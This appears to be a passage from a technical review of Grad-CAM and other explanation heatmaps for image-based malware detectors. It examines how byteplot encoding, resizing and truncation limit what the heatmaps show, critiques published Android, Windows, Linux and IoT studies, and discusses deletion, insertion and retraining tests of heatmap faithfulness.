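Shrinking the 200,000-byte file to 50,176 pixels leaves about four bytes per pixel. Each pixel covers 3.5 rows but only 1.1 columns, so it mostly blends bytes that are 256 positions apart rather than neighbours. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2022) call this resampling noise in *SeqNet* and give an example where bytes from two unrelated instructions merge into one value.

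Some image software computes each new pixel by blending only the four nearest original pixels. The resized image then uses at most 448 of the 781 rows, so more than 40% of the bytes cannot affect the verdict, even if they lie under the brightest cell.

*High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) shrank the byteplot of a Windows program to 224 × 224 pixels and enlarged it again. Many pixel values then clustered between 50 and 90, probably because the software had averaged dark and bright bytes. An analyst who finds a server address under a highlight therefore cannot assume that the network recognised the address.

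Detectors lose useful information this way. *DexRay* (2021), which draws Android bytecode as an image one pixel high, tested five lengths from 256 to 65,536 pixels. Detection was worse at the three lengths below 16,384 pixels than at 16,384, and worst at 256.

### What truncation hides

After truncation, the heatmap covers only the bytes that remain. For detectors trained on the Kaggle firmware set, these are the first 1,024, or 0.5% of a 200,000-byte program. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map then covers only about 21 bytes, but no cell covers a payload later in the file, such as an attack routine at offset 50,000. Because Grad-CAM scales each heatmap to its own maximum, some part of the first 1,024 bytes will almost always look important.

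Truncation can remove evidence from a file without lowering a detector's accuracy. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the first 4 kilobytes of Windows programs were enough to classify them as well as the whole file did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999997. Yet a gradient-based explanation placed 86% of the importance in the body of the file. A detector given only the start of a file can thus reach the same verdicts from different evidence, and its heatmap would be a poor guide to where the malicious code is. Xu and colleagues note that viruses often attach themselves to the end of the files they infect, which is the part that truncation removes first.

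Bhavikatti and Stamp kept the first 50,176 bytes, one for each pixel of a 224 × 224 image. Each cell then covers 1,024 bytes, in 32 strips of 32 bytes, and no pixel blends several bytes. But the network would not receive the last three-quarters of a 200,000-byte program.

### Highlights under other encodings

On a Hilbert curve, a highlighted cell of the feature map marks a single continuous stretch of the file only if it lines up with the squares from which the curve is built. Otherwise it marks a few separate stretches. In the earlier 4 × 4 example, the top-right quarter holds bytes 12 to 15, but the four central positions hold bytes 2, 7, 8 and 13. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, the cells of an 8 × 8 feature map line up with the squares, and each stands for 3,125 consecutive bytes of the 200,000-byte file. The cells of a 7 × 7 map each overlap four squares, which can come from distant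 parts of the file.

A highlight in a byte-pair table marks a set of byte pairs, not a location in the file. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers about 37 values for each byte, or roughly 1,340 pairs. The cell in the third row and third column covers the values 73 to 109 for both bytes, which include the letters I to Z and a to m, so a highlight there may point to text. An analyst can search the file for these pairs, but they may occur in hundreds of places, and the heatmap does not distinguish between them.

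The spiral images that Bhavikatti and Stamp tested have the same limitation. They arrange bytes by how informative they were to a random forest, with the most informative in the centre, so a bright centre does not show whether the highlighted bytes came from the start, middle or end of the program.

### Listing the sections under a highlight

An analyst usually wants the name of a section, such as `.rodata`, rather than a range of offsets. de Jonge (2026), in *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, automated this step for Windows and Linux byteplots:

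1. Enlarge the heatmap to the size of the original byteplot, with $H$ rows and $W$ columns.
2. Average the values in each row. This gives a profile $a_r$ of the heatmap from the top of the file to the bottom, and removes the horizontal position.
3. Read the name, offset and size of every section from the file.
4. Convert each section to rows. A section with offset $o$ and size $s$ runs from row $\lfloor o/W \rfloor$ to row $\lfloor (o+s)/W \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
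5. Average $a_r$ over these rows to get the section's score.

The average in step 5 corrects for section size. Suppose `.text` fills 548 rows of the example file with a mean brightness of 0.2, and `.rodata` fills 158 rows with a mean of 0.6. Adding up the brightness of the rows gives about 110 for `.text` and 95 for `.rodata`, so the code seems more important only because there is more of it, whereas the averages rank `.rodata` first. De Jonge checked for a remaining effect of size and found a correlation of only 0.097 between Grad-CAM scores and section sizes.

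Very small neighbouring sections are still practically impossible to tell apart, because several of them can share one row of the byteplot and a 7 × 7 heatmap has only seven independent values from top to bottom. In de Jonge's ELF results, `.init_array` and `.fini_array`, two short lists of functions that run when a program starts and ends, have the same average score to three decimals. A highlight can also straddle a boundary. When Brosolo and colleagues traced a heatmap of the Windows family Vflooder back to the file, the marked area fell between two sections.

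In an ELF file, the section header table can list a size for `.bss` although the section takes up no space in the file, so the procedure should skip `.bss`. De Jonge reports a score of 0.528 for it, which must come from the bytes of other sections. If the malware author has removed the section header table, the analyst can use the segments in the program header table instead, but these are larger and have no names.

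### One-dimensional Grad-CAM

Most of these difficulties come from arranging a sequence of bytes in a rectangle. A one-dimensional CNN keeps the bytes in a line and slides its filters along it. The Grad-CAM calculation is the same, except that each value has a single position $i$ instead of a row and a column. If the feature map has $n$ positions, counted from 0, and the file has $S$ bytes, position $i$ stands for the bytes from $iS/n$ to $(i+1)S/n$. The receptive field also includes bytes outside this range, but only those just before and after it.

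Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-Based Malware Classification Using 1D CNNs*, convert an ordinary 2D CNN into a 1D one by flattening each 3 × 3 filter into a row of nine weights and squaring the step size. This leaves the number of weights and the amount of computation unchanged. They resize each file to 65,536 values. The last feature map of ResNet18 then has 64 positions, and each stands for 3,125 consecutive bytes of a 200,000-byte file.

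Wilkie and colleagues also measured the damage from resizing by shrinking files and enlarging them again. For Android files, the mean squared error was 3,758 for images and 3,238 for sequences, or a typical error per byte of about 61 and 57 on a scale of 0 to 255. The sequences were closer to the original than the images, but still far from it. All six CNN designs they compared classified malware better from one-dimensional sequences than from images, with F1 scores higher by 0.007 to 0.028 on Android files and by 0.002 to 0.031 on Windows files.

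Xu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to SeqNet, their one-dimensional network, which resizes every Windows program to 262,144 values. It reached 97.4% accuracy with about 136,000 weights, while a two-dimensional version reached 96.4%. For four randomly chosen samples, they plotted the heatmap against the file offset and marked the malicious code by hand. The bright positions were close to the marked code. However, they plotted only the key part of each heatmap, scaled to the brightest value in that part, which can make a weak response look strong. They also report that the complete heatmaps contain a lot of noise and that the file header has a strong influence.

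Raff and colleagues did not resize files. Their Windows detector, MalConv, reads files of up to about two million bytes with 128 filters that each cover 500 consecutive bytes. Because the network uses global max pooling, its class activation map marks at most one 500-byte region per filter, or 128 in all. Each region is exactly the filter's receptive field because the network has only one layer of filters.

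In 224 test programs, 15,871 of the 26,232 regions that counted towards "malicious" were in the file header and 2,878 were in `.text`. Raff and colleagues did not correct these counts for section size. A header is usually much shorter than the code, so the difference per byte is probably even larger. Dividing each section's share of the regions by its share of the file's bytes would make the sections comparable.

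## What have heatmaps shown about how detectors decide?

Published heatmaps of malware detectors mostly highlight file headers, stored data and empty or repetitive areas, and less often the code that carries out an attack. A heatmap only shows where the evidence for a class score lies. Researchers then infer why the network uses that area, usually by inspecting the bytes there, and few have tested their inferences.

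### Android apps

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Based IoT Device Malware Detection Mechanism Using Image Visualization* (2022), Naeem, Alshammari and Ullah drew heatmaps for a detector of "IoT device malware", although their programs were Android apps. They fine-tuned Inception-v3, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, on colour images of DEX files. In the R2-D2 images, three consecutive bytes set the red, green and blue values of one pixel. In the MalNet images, a byte's colour channel shows whether it comes from the header, the identifiers and class definitions, or the data.

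The abstract reports accuracies of 98.5% and 91%, but the CNN did not reach either figure.

| Classifier | Benign or malicious (R2-D2) | 19 families (MalNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 96.9% | 78.6% |
| Random forest using Inception-v3's features | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| Logistic regression using the same features | 89.6% | 27.3% |

The random forest classifies each app separately, using 50 numbers from the layer just before the CNN's output. Grad-CAM explains the CNN's class score, so the heatmaps do not explain the decisions of the random forest, which is more accurate. If both models classified the same MalNet test apps, the forest was right and the CNN wrong for at least one app in eight.

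The MalNet figures are also hard to reconcile. The CNN's last layer is a form of logistic regression on those 50 numbers, so a separate logistic regression should come close to the CNN's 78.6%. It reached only 27.3%, probably because of poor training settings. The forest may have an unfair advantage if some of its test apps were also used to train the CNN, which was 92.2% accurate on its training apps.

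Naeem and colleagues computed heatmaps for individual apps and a cumulative heatmap for each family, and recommended both to security analysts. They did not name the parts of the DEX file that the heatmaps highlighted, although the MalNet colours would have made this fairly easy. They also did not test the heatmaps, for example by hiding the bright regions and classifying the images again. They plotted the CNN's features in two dimensions, where harmless and malicious apps formed separate groups, but this plot does not show where in the image the features came from.

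Their network also ends in global max pooling, which keeps only the largest of the 64 values in each of Inception-v3's last feature maps. Grad-CAM gives every value in a map the same weight, so the heatmaps may include regions that had no effect on the score.

In *Towards an interpretable deep learning model for mobile malware detection*, Iadarola, Martinelli and Mercaldo (2021) trained a CNN on 8,446 Android apps from six malware families and a harmless class. Its average accuracy was 96 to 97%. They proposed that analysts use heatmaps to compare models, since two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different parts of a file.

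In a short account of this line of work, Iadarola, Martinelli and Mercaldo describe two apps, one from the FakeInstaller family and one from Airpush, whose greyscale images look alike. Both have a grey area in the lower middle. The FakeInstaller heatmap has several active areas, and the researchers point to the grey area as characteristic of the image. The Airpush heatmap highlights the top instead, which they suggest distinguishes that family.

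The two heatmaps show that the network responded to different places in two similar-looking images. Iadarola and colleagues describe the active areas as symptoms of malicious behaviour. But if the images came from DEX files, the top of each would contain the header and lists of identifiers rather than instructions. Two apps are also too few to describe two families. Iadarola and colleagues leave examining the highlighted source code to future work.

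Other Android studies have tried to make heatmaps more useful or to measure their consistency. *A Semi-Automated Explainability-Driven Approach for Malware Analysis through Deep Learning* (Iadarola and Martinelli, 2021) used activation maps to point analysts to potentially malicious classes, the units of an app's code. Its network classified 8,430 malicious apps with 94.4% accuracy. Ciaramella, Mercaldo and colleagues applied two class-activation methods to an Android detector and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare the heatmaps. A high score shows that the methods produce similar heatmaps, but methods that use the same feature maps can make the same mistakes.

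### Tracing Windows heatmaps back to the file

Brosolo and colleagues used HiResCAM to compute cumulative heatmaps for six CNNs on three Windows collections, then examined some of the highlighted areas in the programs themselves.

| Case | Highlighted area | What the team found | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkern, a virus | The top of the file and an area near the end | The PE header, and a resource section with two text strings typical of programs written in Delphi | These features could form a draft signature |
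| Expiro, which steals information | The end of the section that the packing program UPX creates | Repeated `ff` bytes just before an area of high entropy | Compressed resources identify the family even in packed form |
| A misclassified file from the worm family WBNA | An area unlike the family's usual one | An unusual pattern in the altered `.text` section | The pattern misled the network |

In all three cases, the heatmap shows only the location. The team found the patterns by inspecting the files, and the last column is the team's interpretation.

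The Elkern strings, `DVCLAL` and `PACKAGEINFO`, show that the file was built with Delphi, not what it does. The collection also contains the worm Wabot, which is written in Delphi, so the strings alone would probably not tell the two families apart. Elkern infects other programs, so the strings could come from an infected program rather than from the virus.

The interpretation of the Expiro example cannot apply to the whole family, because about a fifth of its files are not packed. The team calls the repeated bytes a specific signature but does not report how often they occur in other families. The example's family is also not quite clear, because the text describes Expiro while the figure's caption names Elkern.

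The WBNA case shows how an analyst might investigate a mistake by comparing a file's heatmap with the average for its family. However, Brosolo and colleagues describe the heatmaps as based on the predicted class. If that holds here, the misclassified file's heatmap explains its score for the wrong family, and it could differ from the WBNA average even if nothing unusual had happened to the file. Computing the file's heatmap for the WBNA class instead would make the comparison fairer. Restoring the altered `.text` section and classifying the file again would test the explanation directly.

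The team reports that the Expiro heatmap saved it a lot of manual analysis. This is plausible, but each row of a 7 × 7 heatmap covers a seventh of the file, and an analyst might find something distinctive in any seventh of a program by studying it closely. Examining areas the heatmap left dark would show whether the bright ones are more informative.

### Different networks, different evidence

Networks that reach the same verdict can use different parts of the file. For AntiFW, a broad group of Windows trojans, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 mainly used the top of the image, while EfficientNetB0 used other areas. For two families in Malimg, Rbot!gen and Agent.FYI, all three networks used the same areas. A heatmap therefore shows which areas one trained network used, and its bright area may not be the feature that defines the family.

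Many classifiers confuse two variants of the Swizzor trojan in Malimg. The cumulative heatmaps for these variants are almost the same and have no clear bright spot. The team concludes that the network cannot find a feature that distinguishes them. This conclusion fits the classification errors, although a faint average could also come from individual heatmaps with bright spots in different places.

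Brosolo and colleagues compared networks by calculating the SSIM between their cumulative heatmaps for each family. They describe the published result for each pair of networks as an average over all families, but the values for VX-Zoo range from 1.34 to 3.45, and SSIM cannot exceed 1. The values may instead be sums over the collection's 15 families. The most similar pair, VGG16 and IMCFN (a modified VGG16), would then have an average SSIM of only 0.23.

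If ResNet50 and DenseNet121 keep their usual global average pooling, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should produce the same heatmaps for each network. But the SSIM value for this pair of networks is 3.36 with Grad-CAM and 2.93 with HiResCAM. The team may have changed the final layers or processed the heatmaps differently.

Bhavikatti and Stamp tested a MobileNetV2, which does use global average pooling. On heatmaps scaled from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differed by an average of 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is no more than rounding error. The pooling layer explains this match better than the small 7 × 7 grid they attribute it to, because pooling would make the methods match on a grid of any size.

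Brosolo and colleagues also measured how much each network's heatmaps vary between malware families. EfficientNetB0's heatmaps varied most on Malimg and VX-Zoo, with average SSIMs of 0.48 and 0.53, and ResNet50's varied most on Big2015, with 0.54. The team treats greater variety as a sign of robustness and recommends choosing networks partly on this basis. But a network could look at a different place for each family and still fail as soon as a malware author changed the bytes there, so robustness needs a separate test on modified files.

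### Where HiResCAM, SHAP and occlusion agree

*The Road Less Traveled*, by the same team, compares three explanation methods on one network, using the 15 families of VX-Zoo. The network has three convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers before its output, so the proof that HiResCAM is exact does not apply to it. Brosolo and colleagues compared the heatmaps by eye and sorted the families into four groups.

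| Families | What the heatmaps highlight |
|---|---|
| Elkern, Expiro, Inject, Parite, Sality, Virut | Broad areas at the top and bottom of the image |
| AntiFW, Debris, Wabot, WBNA | More specific areas, mostly in or near the header or at the end of the file |
| Nimnul, VB, Vtflooder | Detailed patterns across the image that differ from those of other families |
| Lamer | No recognisable pattern |

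The groups contain only 14 families, because Alman is missing. The methods also agreed less closely than the table suggests. In the largest group, SHAP largely supported HiResCAM for only four of the six families, and in some cases highlighted just the top or just the bottom. For WBNA, HiResCAM marked areas that neither of the other methods did.

The best-supported interpretation is for the Debris family. The heatmaps highlight the area just after the PE header, which is empty in the family's average image. The team also inspected the files and found that only this family has the gap. It concluded that the network recognises Debris by the gap, which is reasonable, although the network might instead respond to the sharp edge where the header ends. An occlusion test could help to decide this, but only if the covering square is not black, because black pixels would leave a run of zeros unchanged.

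The evidence for **Elkern** is less clear. Occlusion found no distinct area for this family, so it does not support the interpretation that the header and resource section matter most, though that interpretation came from another network. The header and the resources may each contain enough evidence on their own that covering one barely changes the output.

**Lamer** files were classified fairly well despite having no common heatmap pattern. The team concluded that the network uses different information in each file. The label may explain why there is no common pattern. The security company Kaspersky uses "Lamer" for programs that share certain techniques rather than code, so the files can have quite different layouts. The average of their heatmaps would be blurred even if each file's heatmap had a clear bright spot.

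The most common finding is that the header matters, and it also dominated the regions that Raff and colleagues counted for MalConv. Brosolo and colleagues consider this reliance sensible, since human analysts also read the header. However, a PE header records details such as the compilation time and the version of the linker, the tool that assembles the finished program. These details can identify a malware family, but they can also identify a single batch of files that one person built on the same day. The heatmap is the same in both cases, and only details that identify the family would help detect next year's malware. Packing also changes the pattern, mostly by moving the highlights from the top of the image to the bottom.

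### Named sections in Windows and Linux programs

De Jonge averaged scores for named sections instead of interpreting single files, and included IoT malware. The dataset has 10,010 programs in 14 classes of equal size. Six classes are ELF files: Mirai, Gafgyt, Tsunami, XorDDoS, HiddenWasp and a harmless class. The other eight are Windows programs, in broad categories such as "worm" and "ransomware". All the malware has been disabled so it cannot run.

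A ResNet-18, a fairly small CNN, classified 99.93% of the test files correctly. De Jonge then applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to every test file and averaged the heatmap values over each section. The scores are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Platform | Section | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | `.rdata` (read-only data) | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| Windows | `.eh_frame` (data for handling errors) | 0.685 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
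| Windows | `.data` | 0.634 | 0.532 | 0.410 |
| Windows | `.text` | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| Linux | `.fini` (code that runs at exit) | 0.572 | 0.330 | 0.237 |
| Linux | `.rodata` | 0.548 | 0.340 | 0.251 |
| Linux | `.data` | 0.531 | 0.300 | 0.159 |
| Linux | `.text` | 0.525 | 0.278 | 0.338 |

For Windows programs, all three methods gave their highest scores to `.rdata`, `.data` and `.eh_frame`. De Jonge suggests that `.rdata` is useful because it contains text, such as a ransom message. The compiler generates `.eh_frame` automatically, so the network may be recognising the tools used to build a program. That would be a weak basis for detection, because a malware author can switch compilers or remove the section. Neither explanation has been tested, for example by compiling the same program with another compiler.

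The PE header, prominent in the VX-Zoo heatmaps, is not among the ten highest-scoring Windows sections here. Its Grad-CAM score is at most 0.111, the score of the tenth section. The two studies used different networks and programs, so the header's importance is not a general property of image-based detectors.

For Linux programs, no section had a clearly higher Grad-CAM score than the rest, and the ten highest scores were all between 0.521 and 0.572. Only three of Grad-CAM's top ten sections were also in SHAP's top ten. De Jonge attributes the even spread of Grad-CAM scores to the variety of the Linux families, which may have similar structures and differ only in small regions.

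Another explanation is that the heatmaps can barely distinguish small neighbouring sections. SHAP gives five of Grad-CAM's top ten sections, including `.got` and `.data`, the same score of 0.159, and Grad-CAM's scores for these five differ by less than 0.01. The Linux scores may therefore show little more than which part of the file the network used.

### Hiding the highlighted sections

De Jonge also tested the rankings by blacking out each family's highest-scoring sections and reclassifying the images. Hiding one section reduced accuracy from 99.93% to 76.96% with Grad-CAM's ranking and to 62.92% with SHAP's. With two sections hidden, Grad-CAM's ranking reduced accuracy to 38.55%, the largest drop of the three methods. With three sections hidden, accuracy was below 50% for every method. Filling the sections with random noise instead of black gave similar results.

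As a baseline, de Jonge hid randomly chosen sections in five runs, which reduced accuracy less than hiding the sections highlighted by any of the three methods. But the random sections were not the same size as the highlighted ones, which could explain part of the difference. In the 200,000-byte example used earlier, `.text` and `.rodata` fill 706 of the 781 rows of the byteplot. Suppose 28 small sections share the other 75 rows. Three sections chosen at random would then miss both large ones about 81% of the time, and in those cases would hide about 1% of the file on average. If a method ranked `.rodata` in its top three, hiding those three sections would hide at least 20% of the file.

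Section sizes correlated only weakly with scores for Grad-CAM, SHAP (0.125) and LIME (0.012), so the methods do not simply favour large sections. However, these correlations do not show how many bytes the experiment hid. A fairer baseline would hide random stretches of the same total length in each file.

The reverse experiment, which hid the lowest-scoring sections, only partly supports the rankings. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% with two sections hidden, but with three hidden it fell to 64.3% for Grad-CAM, about eight points below the random baseline, so the three sections Grad-CAM ranked lowest included something that mattered to the network. SHAP's ranking held up better, with 85.7% accuracy after five sections were hidden.

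Grad-CAM was also much faster than the other methods, explaining the whole test set in 35 seconds, while SHAP took more than 27 minutes and LIME more than 31. That made Grad-CAM about 47 times as fast as SHAP, and accuracy dropped by a similar amount with either method when three or more sections were hidden.

### A dataset that file size can solve

The near-perfect accuracy in this experiment may have a simpler source. Cardeira (2026), in *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision*, studied what appears to be the same dataset, with 10,010 disabled programs in the same 14 classes from the same supplier. A random forest given only each file's size classified all the unpacked programs correctly. Every unpacked program also had a near-copy in another part of the data, so the test files were not really new to the network. According to Cardeira, the programs are synthetic, and both effects may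 be weaker in real malware.

A heatmap cannot reveal that a detector relies on file size, because size has no location in the image. When software shrinks byteplots to 224 × 224 pixels, it blends more bytes into each pixel of a large file than of a small one. A network could recognise the resulting texture wherever it is clearest, and Grad-CAM would highlight that place. If that place fell in `.rdata`, an analyst might wrongly conclude that the section's text identified the family. De Jonge's experiment shows that changing certain sections disrupts this network, but not that the network learned anything about malware from them.

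Cardeira also trained a ResNet-18 on several encodings and compared their HiResCAM heatmaps. Heatmaps for byteplots of unpacked files were broad, and those for byte-pair tables had no distinct regions. Heatmaps for entropy maps varied most between families, which Cardeira considers the strongest evidence in the study that a network learned family-specific structure. The heatmaps could also differ because of file layout that has little to do with the malware itself, especially in a dataset where file size alone is enough to identify the family.

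Blacking out the top or bottom 32 of the 224 rows left the byteplot network's accuracy on unpacked files at 100%. Cardeira concluded that the network uses the image as a whole rather than the header or the padding at the end, and noted that this contradicts the findings on VX-Zoo. The test used only 40 files per family, and the network may have seen some of them during training. It can show that the network does not need the header, but not that the network ignores it.

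### Images of IoT traffic

Heatmaps of network traffic are harder to interpret because traffic has no named sections. In *On the Adoption of Explainable Deep Learning for Image-Based Network Traffic Classification*, Hattak, Martinelli and colleagues used TON_IoT, which contains normal and attack traffic from a laboratory network. Their software joins the bytes of successive packets, including the headers with addresses and port numbers, until they fill an image. A CNN separated normal from malicious traffic with 99.1% accuracy on 2,764 test images. With ten classes, its accuracy was 89.9%, while ResNet50 and VGG16 both reached 94.8%.

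The team then applied three methods to the CNN: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, which weights the gradients differently, and Score-CAM, which replaces gradients with the effect of each feature map on the class score. The three methods usually highlighted the same areas, and the team concluded that these are the most relevant parts of the image. The team did not identify the packet fields in those areas. Packets vary in length, so an address can appear at a different position in every image, and one heatmap cell can cover parts of several packets.

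The missing link to packet fields makes the detector harder to judge, because a network can recognise attacks by address alone if the attacking machines in a laboratory keep the same addresses throughout the recording. The CNN would then be useless against attackers with other addresses, but its heatmaps could look just as consistent. Hattak and colleagues also write that the heatmaps let them certify that the methods identify backdoor traffic with 100% accuracy. But Grad-CAM and related methods only locate evidence for a class that the network or the user has already chosen, and do not classify traffic themselves.

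Explanations based on traffic statistics are easier to check. In *Explainable Deep Malware Detection in IoT Devices Using CNN-BiLSTM*, Amin, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two IoT traffic datasets, N-BaIoT and IoT-23, and reached up to 98.2% accuracy. They used SHAP to rank the input features instead of drawing a heatmap. The top-ranked features included the average traffic between pairs of hosts, the weight of flows on particular ports, and how much the traffic varied over time. An analyst can compare this list with what is known about botnets. For example, heavy reliance on a port might reflect Mirai's Telnet scans, or just the ports the researchers used when recording the attacks.

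## Do the heatmaps show what the model really uses?

Researchers usually check a heatmap by altering the regions it marks and measuring how the network's output changes. If the network relies on those regions, hiding them should quickly lower the probability it assigns to the class. Visual inspection can't replace this test, because an accurate heatmap can look wrong to a person, and one patch of a byteplot looks as plausible as another.

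### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two automatic tests. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap values.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time, for example by setting them to 0.
3. After each step, record the probability that the network gives to the class.
4. Calculate the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average of the recorded probabilities.

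The insertion test does the reverse, starting with a blurred copy of the image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. A good heatmap has a low deletion average and a high insertion average. The table shows both tests for one imaginary malware image.

| Pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
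| Insertion | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Some researchers subtract the deletion average from the insertion average to get a single faithfulness score, here 0.68 − 0.36 = 0.32. A random order of pixels scores about 0 if both tests fill in missing pixels the same way, because removing a random quarter of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random three quarters.

Each average needs to be compared with the average for a random order. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant-disease photographs, reports insertion averages of 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.925 for a variant of it. A random order reached 0.902, so the heatmaps added only 0.02 to 0.03.

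Grad-CAM does reasonably well on ordinary photographs. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues measured an average deletion score of 0.123 and an average insertion score of 0.677. LIME did slightly better on both tests (0.122 and 0.694), and a sliding grey square did slightly worse (0.142 and 0.662). Their own method, RISE, did best (0.108 and 0.727). It hides random parts of the image and averages the patterns that left the probability high, but it needed 8,000 runs of the network for each image, far more than Grad-CAM.

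### Half-erased images are unlike anything in training

The main objection to these tests is that a network may fail on a half-erased image simply because it has never encountered one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it. A steep fall in the deletion test may therefore reflect unfamiliar images rather than a good heatmap.

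Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the marked pixels from all training and test images and trains a new network on the result. They first tested it on artificial data in which only four of the 16 numbers in each example were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless numbers first. When they removed numbers in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed constant until all 12 useless numbers were gone. On photographs, ROAR found that plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method were no better than a random ranking. They did not test Grad-CAM.

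One problem with retraining is that it produces a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Repeated evidence is a problem, as it is for occlusion, because the new network can learn from the copy that remains. The method also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of explanation method and share of removed pixels.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified a further flaw, which is that the shape of the erased area can give away the answer. Suppose the heatmaps for Mirai always marked the top of the file and those for Gafgyt always marked the bottom. After deletion, a retrained network could separate the two families by the position of the black area, without reading any of the remaining bytes. Accuracy would stay high, and the test would wrongly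 condemn the heatmaps. Rong and colleagues express this as

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the damaged image, $C$ is the class, and $M$ is the mask, which records which pixels are missing. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side is how much the damaged image reveals about the class, which determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The other two terms cancel out if the mask is hard to guess from the damaged image. If the missing pixels are simply filled with black, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and the mask's information about the class distorts the result.

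Rong and colleagues therefore fill each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes it hard to spot. Results with and without retraining were then so similar that the team could skip retraining, which saved up to 99% of the computation. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), this method also has problems, because blurring a heatmap can improve its result in both tests without adding any information about the network. This could favour Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are smooth enlargements of a small grid. A newer method, *F-Fidelity* (2024), instead fine-tunes the network on images with missing parts, so that such images are no longer unlike its training data.

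These methods were developed mainly on photographs. In a byteplot, black and grey fillings are not neutral, just as in occlusion, and blending neighbouring pixels mixes bytes that are a row apart in the file. But de Jonge got similar results with black and with random noise, so the choice of filling does not always matter.

Researchers also disagree about which test unfamiliar images affect more. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from an image with no content. It also reports that deletion gives better scores to sharp heatmaps and insertion to spread-out ones. *AgroVisNet* considers insertion more informative for its photographs, in which a leaf fills most of the image.

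### Two reasonable tests can disagree

Two tests can rank the same heatmaps in opposite order even without unfamiliar images. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for several existing measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of these measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, resemble deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the marked part is hidden, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the marked part remains visible, and lower is better.

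Suppose a malicious file contains the same attack message in two places, A and B, and has an unusual header, C. The network gives these probabilities for "malicious":

| Visible parts | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| A only | 0.6 |
| C only | 0.1 |

One heatmap marks A and another marks C. Hiding A changes nothing because B contains the same message, so A's comprehensiveness is 0. Hiding C lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, so C's comprehensiveness is 0.3, and C is the better explanation by this measure. But A is better by sufficiency, because keeping only A lowers the probability by 0.3, to 0.6, while keeping only C lowers it by 0.8, to 0.1.

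Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure must depend on the purpose of the explanation. An analyst looking for text that identifies the malware would want to know about A, while a developer who wants to know which single change would weaken the detector needs to know about C.

### Eight encodings of the same programs

Bhavikatti and Stamp ran deletion, insertion and stability tests on malware images. They used 1,000 programs from each of 17 Windows families and drew every program in eight ways:

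- a byteplot;
- an entropy map along a Hilbert curve;
- a byte-class image, which gives each type of byte, such as printable characters or control characters, its own colour;
- the same byte classes along a Hilbert curve;
- HIT, which puts entropy in the red and blue channels and byte classes in the green one;
- a byte-pair table;
- a byte-pair table in polar coordinates, which turns the square table into a disc;
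- the spiral, with the most informative bytes in the centre.

They trained a separate MobileNetV2 on each encoding, with 70% of the files for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. For the faithfulness score, they took 200 images per encoding from the whole collection, so most were probably training images. In the deletion test, they removed 10% of the pixels at a time and replaced them with the image's average value. In the insertion test, they started from a blank image and restored 10% of the pixels at a time. For the stability test, they added slight random noise to 50 images per encoding and recomputed the heatmaps. The stability column gives the rank correlation between the original and recomputed heatmaps, which is 1 if the noise leaves the order of the pixels unchanged.

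| Encoding | Accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy map, Hilbert | 68.8% | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.121 | 0.818 |
| Byte pairs, polar | 60.9% | 0.065 | 0.294 | 0.229 | 0.687 |
| Byte pairs, square | 60.1% | 0.075 | 0.182 | 0.106 | 0.835 |
| Byteplot | 59.2% | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.056 | 0.934 |
| Byte classes | 53.6% | 0.059 | 0.176 | 0.118 | 0.944 |
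| HIT | 53.2% | 0.093 | 0.188 | 0.095 | 0.889 |
| Spiral | 48.9% | 0.071 | 0.152 | 0.081 | 0.547 |
| Byte classes, Hilbert | 43.3% | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.053 | 0.917 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave practically identical heatmaps in this study because the network ends in global average pooling. The scores therefore apply to both methods.

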